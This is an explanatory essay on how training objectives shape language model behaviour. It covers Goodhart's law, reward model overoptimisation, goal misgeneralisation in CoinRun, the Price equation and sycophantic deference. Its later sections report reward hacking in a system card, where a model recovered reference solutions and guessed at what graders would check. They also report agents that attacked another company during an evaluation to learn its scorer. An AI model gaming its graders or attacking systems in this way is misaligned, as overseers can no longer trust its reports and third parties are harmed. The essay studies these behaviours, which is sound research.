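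Accuracy also fell as the number of steps through the alphabet increased, which next-word prediction alone does not imply. A shift of 13 needs the most steps, because a model can decode larger shifts by counting forwards, yet accuracy jumped at 13, the most common shift online. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models combined error-prone reasoning with memorisation and a bias towards probable words.

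OpenAI's o1 was a stronger test because it had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, found that its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Task frequency mattered much less. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, and a gap reappeared only when the researchers made some of them harder, such as by having it sort words that all began with the letter i. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent, but used far more tokens when working with second letters.

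The tested version of o1 was a preview from September 2024, and later models are much more capable. Related work up to 2026 has found similar patterns, but it does not establish how large the effect is in the newest reasoning models. According to *CipherBank* (2025), models generally decode familiar text, such as Shakespeare quotations, better than the kind of private data people might want to encrypt. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o correctly set out the steps for a shift of three but then wrote "ranker", although the letters spelled "rakibo".

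*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports a test in which models had to put scrambled Chinese, Japanese and Korean expressions back in order. They recovered 30.2 per cent of the common expressions and 9.9 per cent of the rare ones. Recovery also depended on how the expressions were scrambled, so frequency was only part of the explanation.

### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (2021), a reinforcement learning paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes the much bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. One of its examples is a kitchen robot whose reward measures only cleanliness. To earn much reward, the robot would need to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, remember where things belong and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. Another example is AlphaZero, a program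 that learned board games from a reward for winning and developed its own openings and tactics. Silver and his colleagues conjectured that a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would become generally intelligent, but they gave no guarantee of how much experience it would need.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number is a poor way to represent conflicting goals. A kitchen robot has to weigh speed against safety, and the right balance may change after its designers have fixed the formula. David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that standard rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, cannot express some tasks.

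Both criticisms concern whether a reward can specify what people want. Explaining an existing model poses a different problem, because a reward that could have produced an ability did not necessarily produce it. A cleaning robot could perhaps learn language because language helped it wash the dishes, but today's chatbots learned it by predicting human text, mostly before any training that rewarded good answers.

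In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, and that the resulting model need not want reward. An objective-based explanation is consistent with this, because it covers only how a trait arose and not what the model is trying to do.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

The main obstacle to inferring behaviour from the objective is underspecification, which Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data similar to the training data but differ in other ways.

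D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic model. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day give the same early growth as rates of 0.5 and 0.3, so the two epidemics look the same in the first weeks of data. Yet the first peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 9 per cent. Neural networks have far more parameters, so there are more ways for them to fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues also trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their scores were nearly identical on ordinary photographs but varied more on distorted ones, such as pixelated images.

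In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent when they had to recognise, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

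These networks are old and small, but the point does not depend on their size. An objective cannot explain a difference between two models that score equally on it, though it may explain what they have in common. If flattery appears in all twenty training runs with different seeds, the objective may explain it, but so may the shared data or architecture. If flattery appears in only seven, the objective cannot be the whole explanation.

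### Changing the fine-tuning objective

Another way to test how much the objective matters is to change it while keeping the data the same. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with six objectives on harmless material, including school maths problems. They then measured how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training, produced harmful answers. They also asked the models questions that test for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the Dark Triad.

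The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the maths problems. The jailbreak figures are averages over all attacks and all amounts of training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Objective | Difference from plain imitation | Jailbreak success (%) | Dark Triad answers after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | none | 8.5 ± 1.2 | increase |
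| KL-regularised fine-tuning | penalises drift from the original model | 11.5 ± 1.6 | no significant change |
| DPO | compares preferred and rejected answers | 9.1 ± 1.3 | increase |
| ORPO | adds such a comparison to imitation | 6.8 ± 1.0 | no significant change |
| Inoculation prompting | asks for bad behaviour in half the prompts | 10.1 ± 1.4 | increase |
| Conditional fine-tuning | labels prompts as safe or unsafe | 9.5 ± 1.4 | smaller increase |

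Vennemeyer and colleagues report that jailbreak success was similar for all objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training and diverged by 200,000 to 400,000. They conclude that the objective becomes a main influence on safety as training goes on. The low figure for ORPO fits that conclusion, but the data differed slightly between conditions. Inoculation prompting changed the prompts. DPO and ORPO added unsafe answers as examples to reject, which may be why ORPO did well.

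The cleanest comparison is between supervised fine-tuning and its KL-regularised version, which uses the same examples and adds only a penalty term to the objective. The difference in Dark Triad answers supports the conclusion, but the jailbreak result counts against it because the models trained with the penalty were more vulnerable on average. Vennemeyer and colleagues nevertheless describe the penalty as protective and supervised fine-tuning as one of the riskiest choices. On the other three datasets, the confidence intervals of all six objectives overlap.

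The Dark Triad results are also relevant to underspecification. Scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed fairly stable under most objectives, so those tests would not have revealed the change in personality. This confirms with recent models that models with similar scores can behave differently, although here the objectives differed as well as the models.

Changing the objective evidently changed a trait that the objective did not measure. The drift towards narcissistic-sounding answers was probably a side effect of long training, which the KL penalty limited along with other changes. A model does not need to sound narcissistic to predict the solution to a maths problem, and nothing suggests that such answers lowered the loss. A trait can therefore depend on the choice of objective and still be a byproduct.

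### Stories that fit any outcome

Gould and Lewontin's complaint about theories that cannot fail also applies to explanations of model behaviour. If a model writes long answers, the extra steps might help it avoid mistakes, but short answers might also help by giving it fewer opportunities to make them. Someone ready to accept either explanation can account for answers of any length. Similarly, if the reward is zero whatever an agent does, every possible behaviour maximises it, so calling a behaviour optimal for some reward is uninformative unless the reward is specified.

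The o1 study is vulnerable to a version of this problem. McCoy and colleagues took o1's improvement over earlier models as a sign of training for reasoning, and its remaining sensitivity to probability as a sign of next-word prediction. They could have explained other results too, by crediting the reasoning stage if the sensitivity had disappeared or pretraining if nothing had changed. Their explanation is reasonable, but to test it they would have needed to predict the size of the remaining effect.

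The original experiments made predictions that could more easily have failed. McCoy and colleagues named one objective and used it to predict which tasks should be hard. They estimated how common each task was by counting examples in a large collection of web text, without using the models' scores. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80 per cent of the time in alphabetical order and 32 per cent in reverse. They also identified a case where the effect should be absent, which was sorting numbers, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. If GPT-4 were simply bad at working backwards, it should have struggled with descending numbers too.

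GPT-4's accuracy at counting words correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is in text (0.84) than with how large the number is (0.70). The length of a list therefore seems to explain the model's miscounts less well than the frequency of the number does.

GPT-4 decoded shifts of one and three better than rot-13, which does not fit the theory, because rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the paper examined. The paper suggests that GPT-4's training data might contain a different mix of documents. That may be right, but OpenAI has not published the data, and a theory becomes hard to refute if its defenders can always appeal to unseen data. The paper reports the mismatch openly, so others can count it against the theory.

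The claim that a model flatters users because flattery improved its reward needs the same kind of commitment. Whoever makes it should say which reward, at which stage of training, and roughly how much flattery adds to the score of an otherwise identical answer. They should also predict something they have not yet checked, for example that flattery will grow fastest on the kinds of question where it raises the reward model's score most. If it grows just as fast where it leaves the score unchanged or lowers it, that counts against the claim.

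## Proxy objectives

Developers rarely have a formula for what they want a model to do, so they train it on a proxy objective, a measured stand-in for the intended one, such as a reward model's estimate of what contractors would like. The finished model can then depart from the developers' wishes in two ways. The proxy may differ from the intended objective, for example because the reward model scores longer responses higher. Alignment researchers often call this outer misalignment. Or the model may have learned to pursue a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour in training, which they often call inner misalignment.

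The training objective explains a model's behaviour well when the proxy is faulty, because the model does what the proxy rewarded. It explains less when the model learns the wrong goal, because it accounts for the model's behaviour in training but not for which of several equally rewarded goals the model learned.

### Two questions about a trait

To classify a trait, ask whether it raised the measured score during training and whether the developers wanted it.

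| | Did it raise the measured score in training? | Did the developers want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended improvement | yes | yes |
| Reward hacking | yes | no |
| Goal misgeneralisation | yes | in training, but not in new situations |
| Byproduct | no | either |

A model that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests can hack the reward by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.8 describes a real example of reward hacking, in which the model sometimes recovered reference solutions left behind in its training environment.

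Reward hacking supports explaining a model's behaviour by its training objective, because the unwanted trait is the one that was rewarded. People often cite it, however, as proof that developers cannot control a model through its reward. It also suggests a remedy, which is to repair the tests so that the trick stops earning reward. This may be incomplete, since in experiments described in a later section, models that had learned to hack rewards went on to misbehave more broadly.

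Almost any proxy can be hacked in principle. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable if changing behaviour to raise the proxy can never lower the true reward. They found that a non-trivial proxy meets this condition only if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward. Few developers could write such a proxy. Whether a model actually hacks a proxy depends on how strongly training optimises for it and on whether the model ever finds a way to exploit it.

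### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse once authorities rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the popular version combines.

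In the *regressional* form, the measure equals the true goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall people tend to be better at the game, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure.

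In the *extremal* form, selection reaches a range where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, which are also the most damaging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a counterpart in language models. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, it will keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra words have stopped helping.

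The *causal* form arises when someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it track the goal. A teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering the records, but the pupils learn nothing from this. Length can fail as a measure in the same way, because informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer adds no information.

The *adversarial* form requires a second agent with its own goals. In a popular story that Manheim and Garrabrant consider historically doubtful, British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that their results might not extrapolate to models that could.

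The length example shows why an explanation has to specify the stage of training. Suppose that contractors cared only about information. The answers they preferred tended to be longer, as the small balls in Sober's toy were green, but the contractors did not choose them for their length. Once a reward model has learned to score length itself, however, long answers earn more reward, so the reinforcement stage selects for length. A developer would therefore call the wordiness a byproduct after studying only the contractors, but reward hacking after studying only the reward model.

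### What noise does to a score

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Let X be an answer's true value and Z an error that is independent of it, so that the measured score is S = X + Z. Suppose that X and Z both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected true value of an answer with score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}\, s$$

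If the true value and the error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, and an answer that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1. The two then have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any score. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, the fraction would be one quarter and the expected true value would be 0.5.

In this model, the true value falls short of the score but still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score, so more optimisation always helps. Gao and colleagues concluded that if the true value falls as the score rises, either the errors have a different distribution or another form of Goodhart's law is involved.

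In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur, determines which version applies.

For example, suppose the true values of answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A faulty checker measures these values exactly, except that it adds 10 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. An answer that scores 3 almost certainly has a true value of 3, but one that scores 10 almost certainly received the bonus and has a true value of about 0. A moderate search for high scores would therefore find better answers than a very hard search, which would find average answers that received the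 bonus.

These formulas leave out how a reward model's errors repeat during training. If the reward model gives a phrase too high a score once, it will do so again, so training can teach the AI to use that phrase habitually. Errors that changed at random each time the reward model scored the same answer would largely cancel out over many updates.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Measuring this effect with people would require an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and then optimised answers against the proxies.

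They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, without any change to the language model's parameters. They measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With d for its square root, the gold reward followed

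$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall, while the proxy's own score keeps climbing. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/2β, and the whole gain has gone by twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

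Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then checked it at n up to 60,000. This was a real prediction, which objective-based explanations too often lack. Larger proxies had smaller values of β and so lost less at high optimisation. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

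They attributed the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because optimisation moved the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. In best-of-n sampling, the model's parameters stayed the same, so only selection by the proxy can have made the answers worse. However, the curve does not show which traits the proxy overvalued, and some of the traits that became more common among the chosen answers may have been byproducts that accompanied the overvalued ones.

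Later work has extended these experiments, which used GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again followed the formula for reinforcement learning, which fit with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the objective did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. The proxy therefore remains even without a separate reward model, because the preference pairs still contain it.

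*Correlated Proxies* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, defines reward hacking as a case where a proxy correlates with the true reward over a starting model's behaviour, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. A disappointing gain in true reward does not meet this definition.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, their theory implies that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

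$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

They treat optimisation as picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons. The best of a set of normal draws improves very slowly as the set grows, which is why the gain depends on a logarithm. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, raising M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40 per cent.

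To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels were exact, and for about 95 to 96 per cent when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the formula. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training that model, so it remains open whether the formula holds for reinforcement learning. In all the work that uses a gold reward model, that model is itself a proxy for what people want.

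### A goal that coincided with the reward

Even a proxy that matches the developers' wishes perfectly in training can produce a model with the wrong goal. In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles in computer-generated levels. The network was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was at the far right end of every training level.

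The researchers then placed the coin at random elsewhere in the level. The agent still dealt skilfully with the obstacles, but it commonly ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though reaching the end no longer earned reward.

The reward was specified correctly and given only for reaching the coin. But in the training levels, running to the right-hand end and fetching the coin earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, applied to goals. By Sober's definition, training selected for running right, because running right caused the agent to reach the coin. The objective therefore explains why the agent runs right, but not why it did not become a coin-seeker that also ran right.

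Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved away from the end in a small share of levels. As that share rose, agents missed the coin less often in the test. When the share is small, agents have little incentive to seek the coin itself. If the coin is elsewhere in 2 per cent of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 2 per cent of the available reward.

CoinRun is a simple game, and "goal" here means a pattern of behaviour that researchers inferred by moving one object. The agent may not have represented a destination at all. Even so, researchers cannot tell from good training performance which of two goals a system has learned if both would produce the same behaviour in every training situation.

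### Genetic fitness and human goals

Some writers on AI risk find the same problem in human evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with the example of squirrels. Squirrels with an urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter and breed, so the urge spread, although squirrels probably understand neither winter nor heredity. People similarly inherited a liking for sweet food because sweetness once went with nutrition, but now that they can manufacture sweets, this liking harms their health. They also use contraception, which lets them have sex without passing on their genes. The supplement argues that if selection for passing on genes produced creatures that pursue other things, training for a reward may do so too.

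A taste for sugar is an adaptation in the ordinary biological sense, because it raised fitness where it evolved. The example is therefore closer to the CoinRun agent than to a byproduct. Selection explains the taste, but the taste is for sugar rather than fitness.

The supplement applies the argument to chatbots that flatter their users, claiming that training data fit the goal of helping people and the goal of winning their approval equally well. That is true only if people approve of exactly what helps them. When people rate flattering but unhelpful answers highly, a model that seeks approval gets more reward than one that helps, and its flattery is reward hacking.

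In 2023 Kaj Sotala objected that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a target that selection aims at. The traits that selection favours depend on the circumstances, and selection can reverse direction. Bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote do well in some conditions, for example, but lose out in others to bacteria that save the energy. Throughout its training, by contrast, the Go program AlphaGo received a reward for winning, even as the tactics that won games changed. If Sotala is right, human evolution is a poor guide to AI, because developers can reward one thing consistently from the start.

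Sotala accepted a weaker version of the argument, that drives which once led to reproduction have different consequences in a new environment. He rejected the stronger claim that human history shows a drastic departure is the normal outcome. He pointed out that modern readers still understand what motivates Homer's characters, so human values have not changed beyond recognition.

Defenders of the analogy reply that they need only the weaker version. Some drives, such as curiosity or the fear of death, prescribe no particular action, so people work out for themselves how to satisfy them. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly while the drive stays the same. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then, within a very short time by evolutionary standards, people eradicated smallpox. This argument does not depend on whether selection ever had a single target, and *Brittle Unpredictable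 Proxies* itself grants that natural selection is not a simple or unified process. Sotala answered that people in any era would have cheered the end of a disease. An AI system whose drives extended to new situations in this way might do things that its developers welcomed.

Sotala is right that one species' history cannot establish how far AI systems will depart from their training. But the contrast with AlphaGo is less reassuring than it looks, because CoinRun's reward was also constant throughout training and the agent still learned to run past the coin. A consistent reward helps only if the training situations distinguish the goal it is meant to reward from other goals that would receive as much reward.

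### Does a model come to want reward?

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, which explains why a learned goal might differ from the reward. In GRPO, for example, the reward affects only the updates, and the model does not receive it as an input while writing an answer. Calling it "reward" encourages people to assume that the system wants it.

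He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the computations the robot's network is running at the time, which are about rubbish, bins and how to get from one to the other. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could seize the button and press it, but it would want to do so only if it already cared about the button. Training has strengthened its concern with rubbish instead, so the robot can understand its reward without pursuing it.

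On a modest reading, Turner showed that a trained system need not want reward. The CoinRun agent fits this reading, since it ran past the coin, its only source of reward. But Turner also predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal for its own sake as their main goal. The robot example supports this stronger claim only if training rarely strengthens computations about the button itself. A language model begins reinforcement learning after reading a great deal about exams, marking schemes and software tests, so it already has computations about how someone will judge an answer, which training could strengthen.

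Recent evidence suggests that such computations occur. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 4.8 and used an earlier model to summarise and screen them. In roughly 0.1 per cent of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that diverged from the task's stated purpose. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, and sometimes it presented an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong.

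In one task, an early version of the model had to add a post to a shop's scheduling tool and keep hashtags out of the text. In its written reasoning, the model considered what "the grader" would probably check, although the instructions mentioned no grader. The setting did contain hints of one, such as a bare computer with a single usable application. Anthropic called this kind of speculation the most concerning trend in the model's training, because it suggests that the model may care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding.

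Written reasoning may also understate the trend. Anthropic sampled the network's internal activity at fifty random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes and used a second system to translate it into short descriptions. In about 5 per cent of episodes, the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned. In 0.5 per cent, the awareness looked exploitative, though that figure includes episodes whose prompts did refer to grading. Anthropic called the method preliminary and did not trust it to give precise rates.

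There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic found no clear cases of such overt reasoning in the final model, and unwanted outward behaviour declined overall from earlier models. However, Anthropic commissioned an AI review of its assessment, which pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming of the training process. The company agreed that better measurements would have been desirable. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that many of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

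The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the behaviour was unsurprising, because a grader exists to make the model optimise for the grading. In a case outside training, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked another company during an evaluation mainly to understand how its scorer worked.

This evidence weakens Turner's prediction more than it weakens his account of how reward works. If guessing what a grader will check leads to higher scores, the updates will strengthen the guessing, as he described. The resulting model takes its grader into account, but that does not amount to valuing reward for its own sake. A student can study the marking scheme because she wants a good mark, or because she wants to know what the question means. Some of the model's speculation may likewise have been an attempt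 to understand the task, since people who write vague instructions often do have a definite check in mind.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving the model tasks in which passing the likely check conflicts with what the user evidently wants, and removing hints that a grader is present. A model that had only learned to respond to signs of testing should then do what the user wants. If it still tried to pass the check, this behaviour would have spread beyond the situations in which training rewarded it. Researchers could also test whether training episodes with such speculation scored higher than similar episodes without it. If they did not, the speculation may be a byproduct too, perhaps carried over from text about tests in the pretraining data.

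## How an unrewarded trait spreads

A trait that earns no reward can spread during training in two ways. Rewarded answers may contain the trait, so making those answers more likely also makes it more common. Or the parameters that training changes to improve the rewarded behaviour may also affect the trait, even on questions that never came up in training. The mathematics evolutionary biologists have for both cases applies to models with few changes.

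### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. Soubki and colleagues derive it for a model by treating each pair of a prompt x and an answer a as a member of a population. Each update makes a pair more or less probable, which corresponds to having more or fewer offspring.

Write Pr<sub>t</sub>(x, a) for the probability of a pair at training step t, s<sub>t</sub> for its trait score and T<sub>t</sub> for the trait level, which is the average score. The weight of a pair is the factor by which the update changes its probability:

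$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{\text{Pr}_{t+1}(x,a)}{\text{Pr}_t(x,a)}$$

A weight of 1.2 means that the pair became 20 per cent more probable. The average weight under the old probabilities is exactly 1, because the new probabilities must add up to 1. (This assumes that every answer the model can give after the update was possible before it.) An average over the new probabilities equals an average over the old ones in which each pair counts in proportion to its weight. With Δs<sub>t</sub> for the change in a pair's own score, the change in the trait level is therefore

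$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta T_t &= \mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}[s_t] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_t] - \mathbb{E}[s_t] + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t \Delta s_t] \\
&= \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t \Delta s_t]
\end{aligned}$$

where all the averages use the old probabilities. The last line follows because a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and the average weight is 1.

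The covariance, called the selection term, is positive when the update favours answers with high trait scores. The other part, the transmission term, covers changes in the score of the same answer. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text. It can be nonzero for internal traits, because an update can change the network's activity on identical text.

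### A worked example

Suppose the trait is praise for the user, and an update multiplies the probability of every good answer by 1.2 and of every bad answer by 0.8, whether or not the answer contains praise.

| Answer | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with praise | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Good, without praise | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Bad, with praise | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
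| Bad, without praise | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The level of praise rises from 0.40 to 0.44. If an answer with praise scores 1 and any other scores 0, the covariance is

$$(0.3 \times 1.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8) - 1 \times 0.40 = 0.04$$

which is the whole of the change. Praise spread because 60 per cent of the good answers contained it and only 20 per cent of the bad ones did.

If praise is instead independent of quality, so that 40 per cent of the answers of each kind contain it, the four probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. The same update changes them to 0.24, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.24, and praise stays at 0.40. The covariance is zero, although the model improves just as much.

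In the first version of the example, if updates of this kind continued until every answer was good, praise would reach 60 per cent of answers and stop there, because nothing changes its share among the good answers.

In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) rewrites the selection term as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts a member's weight from its trait. For praise in the first version, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Answers with praise have an average weight of 1.10 and the others 0.93, so the slope is about 0.17, and the product is again 0.04. Selection therefore needs both variation in the trait and a link between the trait and success. If a model never praises anyone, training can't amplify praise, however strongly it would correlate with correct answers.

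### Three experiments

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward function does not explicitly target it and its covariance with the weights, averaged over training, is not zero. This definition is broader than that of a byproduct because it includes untargeted traits that help the model earn reward, such as checking its work.

The first experiment used a table of probabilities instead of a language model. The table had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and each prompt's actions were equally likely at the start. Each prompt-action pair had a fixed quality drawn at random, and higher quality made a reward more likely. The researchers then gave some pairs a trait that was correlated with quality but had no influence on the reward, which made it a byproduct by construction. Across conditions, they varied the strength and direction of the correlation and how common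 the trait was at the start. Training ran for 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. The rewards were the same in every condition, so only the correlation and the starting frequency can explain the differences.

The second experiment tested deference to a user's suggested answer. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong one. Soubki and colleagues used suggestions that were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and also trained models with no suggestions. They did three runs for each condition, and each run consisted of 100 updates, each on 16 new arithmetic questions. They then measured deference on 512 other questions as how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the user suggested it than when the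 user suggested a different wrong one. The measure is 1 for a model that always copies the user's suggestion and 0 for a model that ignores it.

The researchers also used the Price equation to estimate the change in deference. They sampled answers before each update and computed how much the update raised or lowered each answer's probability. Averaged over the three runs, the final estimates were within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

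For the third experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school maths problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 of its internal features. They chose the features before training by how strongly each one's activity correlated with correct answers. Five had the most positive correlations (about 0.25 to 0.27), five had the most negative (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five controls had correlations near zero. They scored each answer on a feature by the feature's highest activity anywhere in the answer. They trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, which kept the transmission term at zero.

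For the ten correlated features (the controls are left out), the changes calculated from the Price equation matched the measured changes across the updates in both size and direction, with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Features generally became more active if they went with correct answers at the start and less active if they went with wrong ones. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates. The share of correct answers in training rose from about 16 to 63 per cent over the run and was still rising after the features had levelled off. The transmission term was zero, so once a feature levelled off, the updates were no longer favouring or disfavouring answers according to it.

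In a further version, the researchers trained all the layers, so that the same text could produce different activity after an update. The transmission term was on average 55 per cent as large as the observed change among the five positively correlated features, but only 2 per cent as large among the negatively correlated ones. Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature's level by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by about 0.15. The first estimates were unreliable because a few heavily weighted answers dominated the samples, but fresh samples confirmed the direction of both effects in all three runs. Someone tracking only the feature's level would have seen it fall and might have wrongly concluded that training was disfavouring the answers that contained it.

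### How much the close fit proves

The close fit between the calculated and observed curves is no evidence that the reward caused the changes. The Price equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of an average and a weight. It does not include the reward, and it holds for any update, even a random change to the parameters. In the table experiment, the researchers knew every probability, so the two curves had to coincide. In the language models, they estimated both sides of the equation from samples, so the agreement shows that the samples were large enough and the software worked. If they had shuffled the rewards at random, the two sides would have agreed just as well, provided the updates were of similar size.

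Gardner recounts a criticism by Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compared the equation to a joke in which footballers, asked how they will win the next match, reply that they will score more goals than the other team. Gardner agreed that the equation does not predict anything, but answered that a child learning the game needs exactly this information, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection in full generality. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, reaches a similar view from the algebra. He shows that the equation is a case of the rule for the change in a product, which holds without any assumption about causes. To attribute causes, someone must specify a comparison by stating what would change and what would stay fixed.

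Two of the three experiments contain such a comparison. In the table, changing the correlation while keeping the rewards fixed changed what happened to the trait. In the deference test, changing how often suggestions were right while keeping the questions the same changed how much the models deferred. These comparisons are good evidence that the correlation with correct answers mattered, and that evidence does not depend on the Price equation.

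Even when suggestions were right only half the time, deference was not necessarily a byproduct, because copying them could still increase reward. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not write out their working, so copying was more accurate than a model's own mental arithmetic whenever that arithmetic was right less than half the time. Deference is still a hitchhiker by the broad definition, because the reward depended only on correctness.

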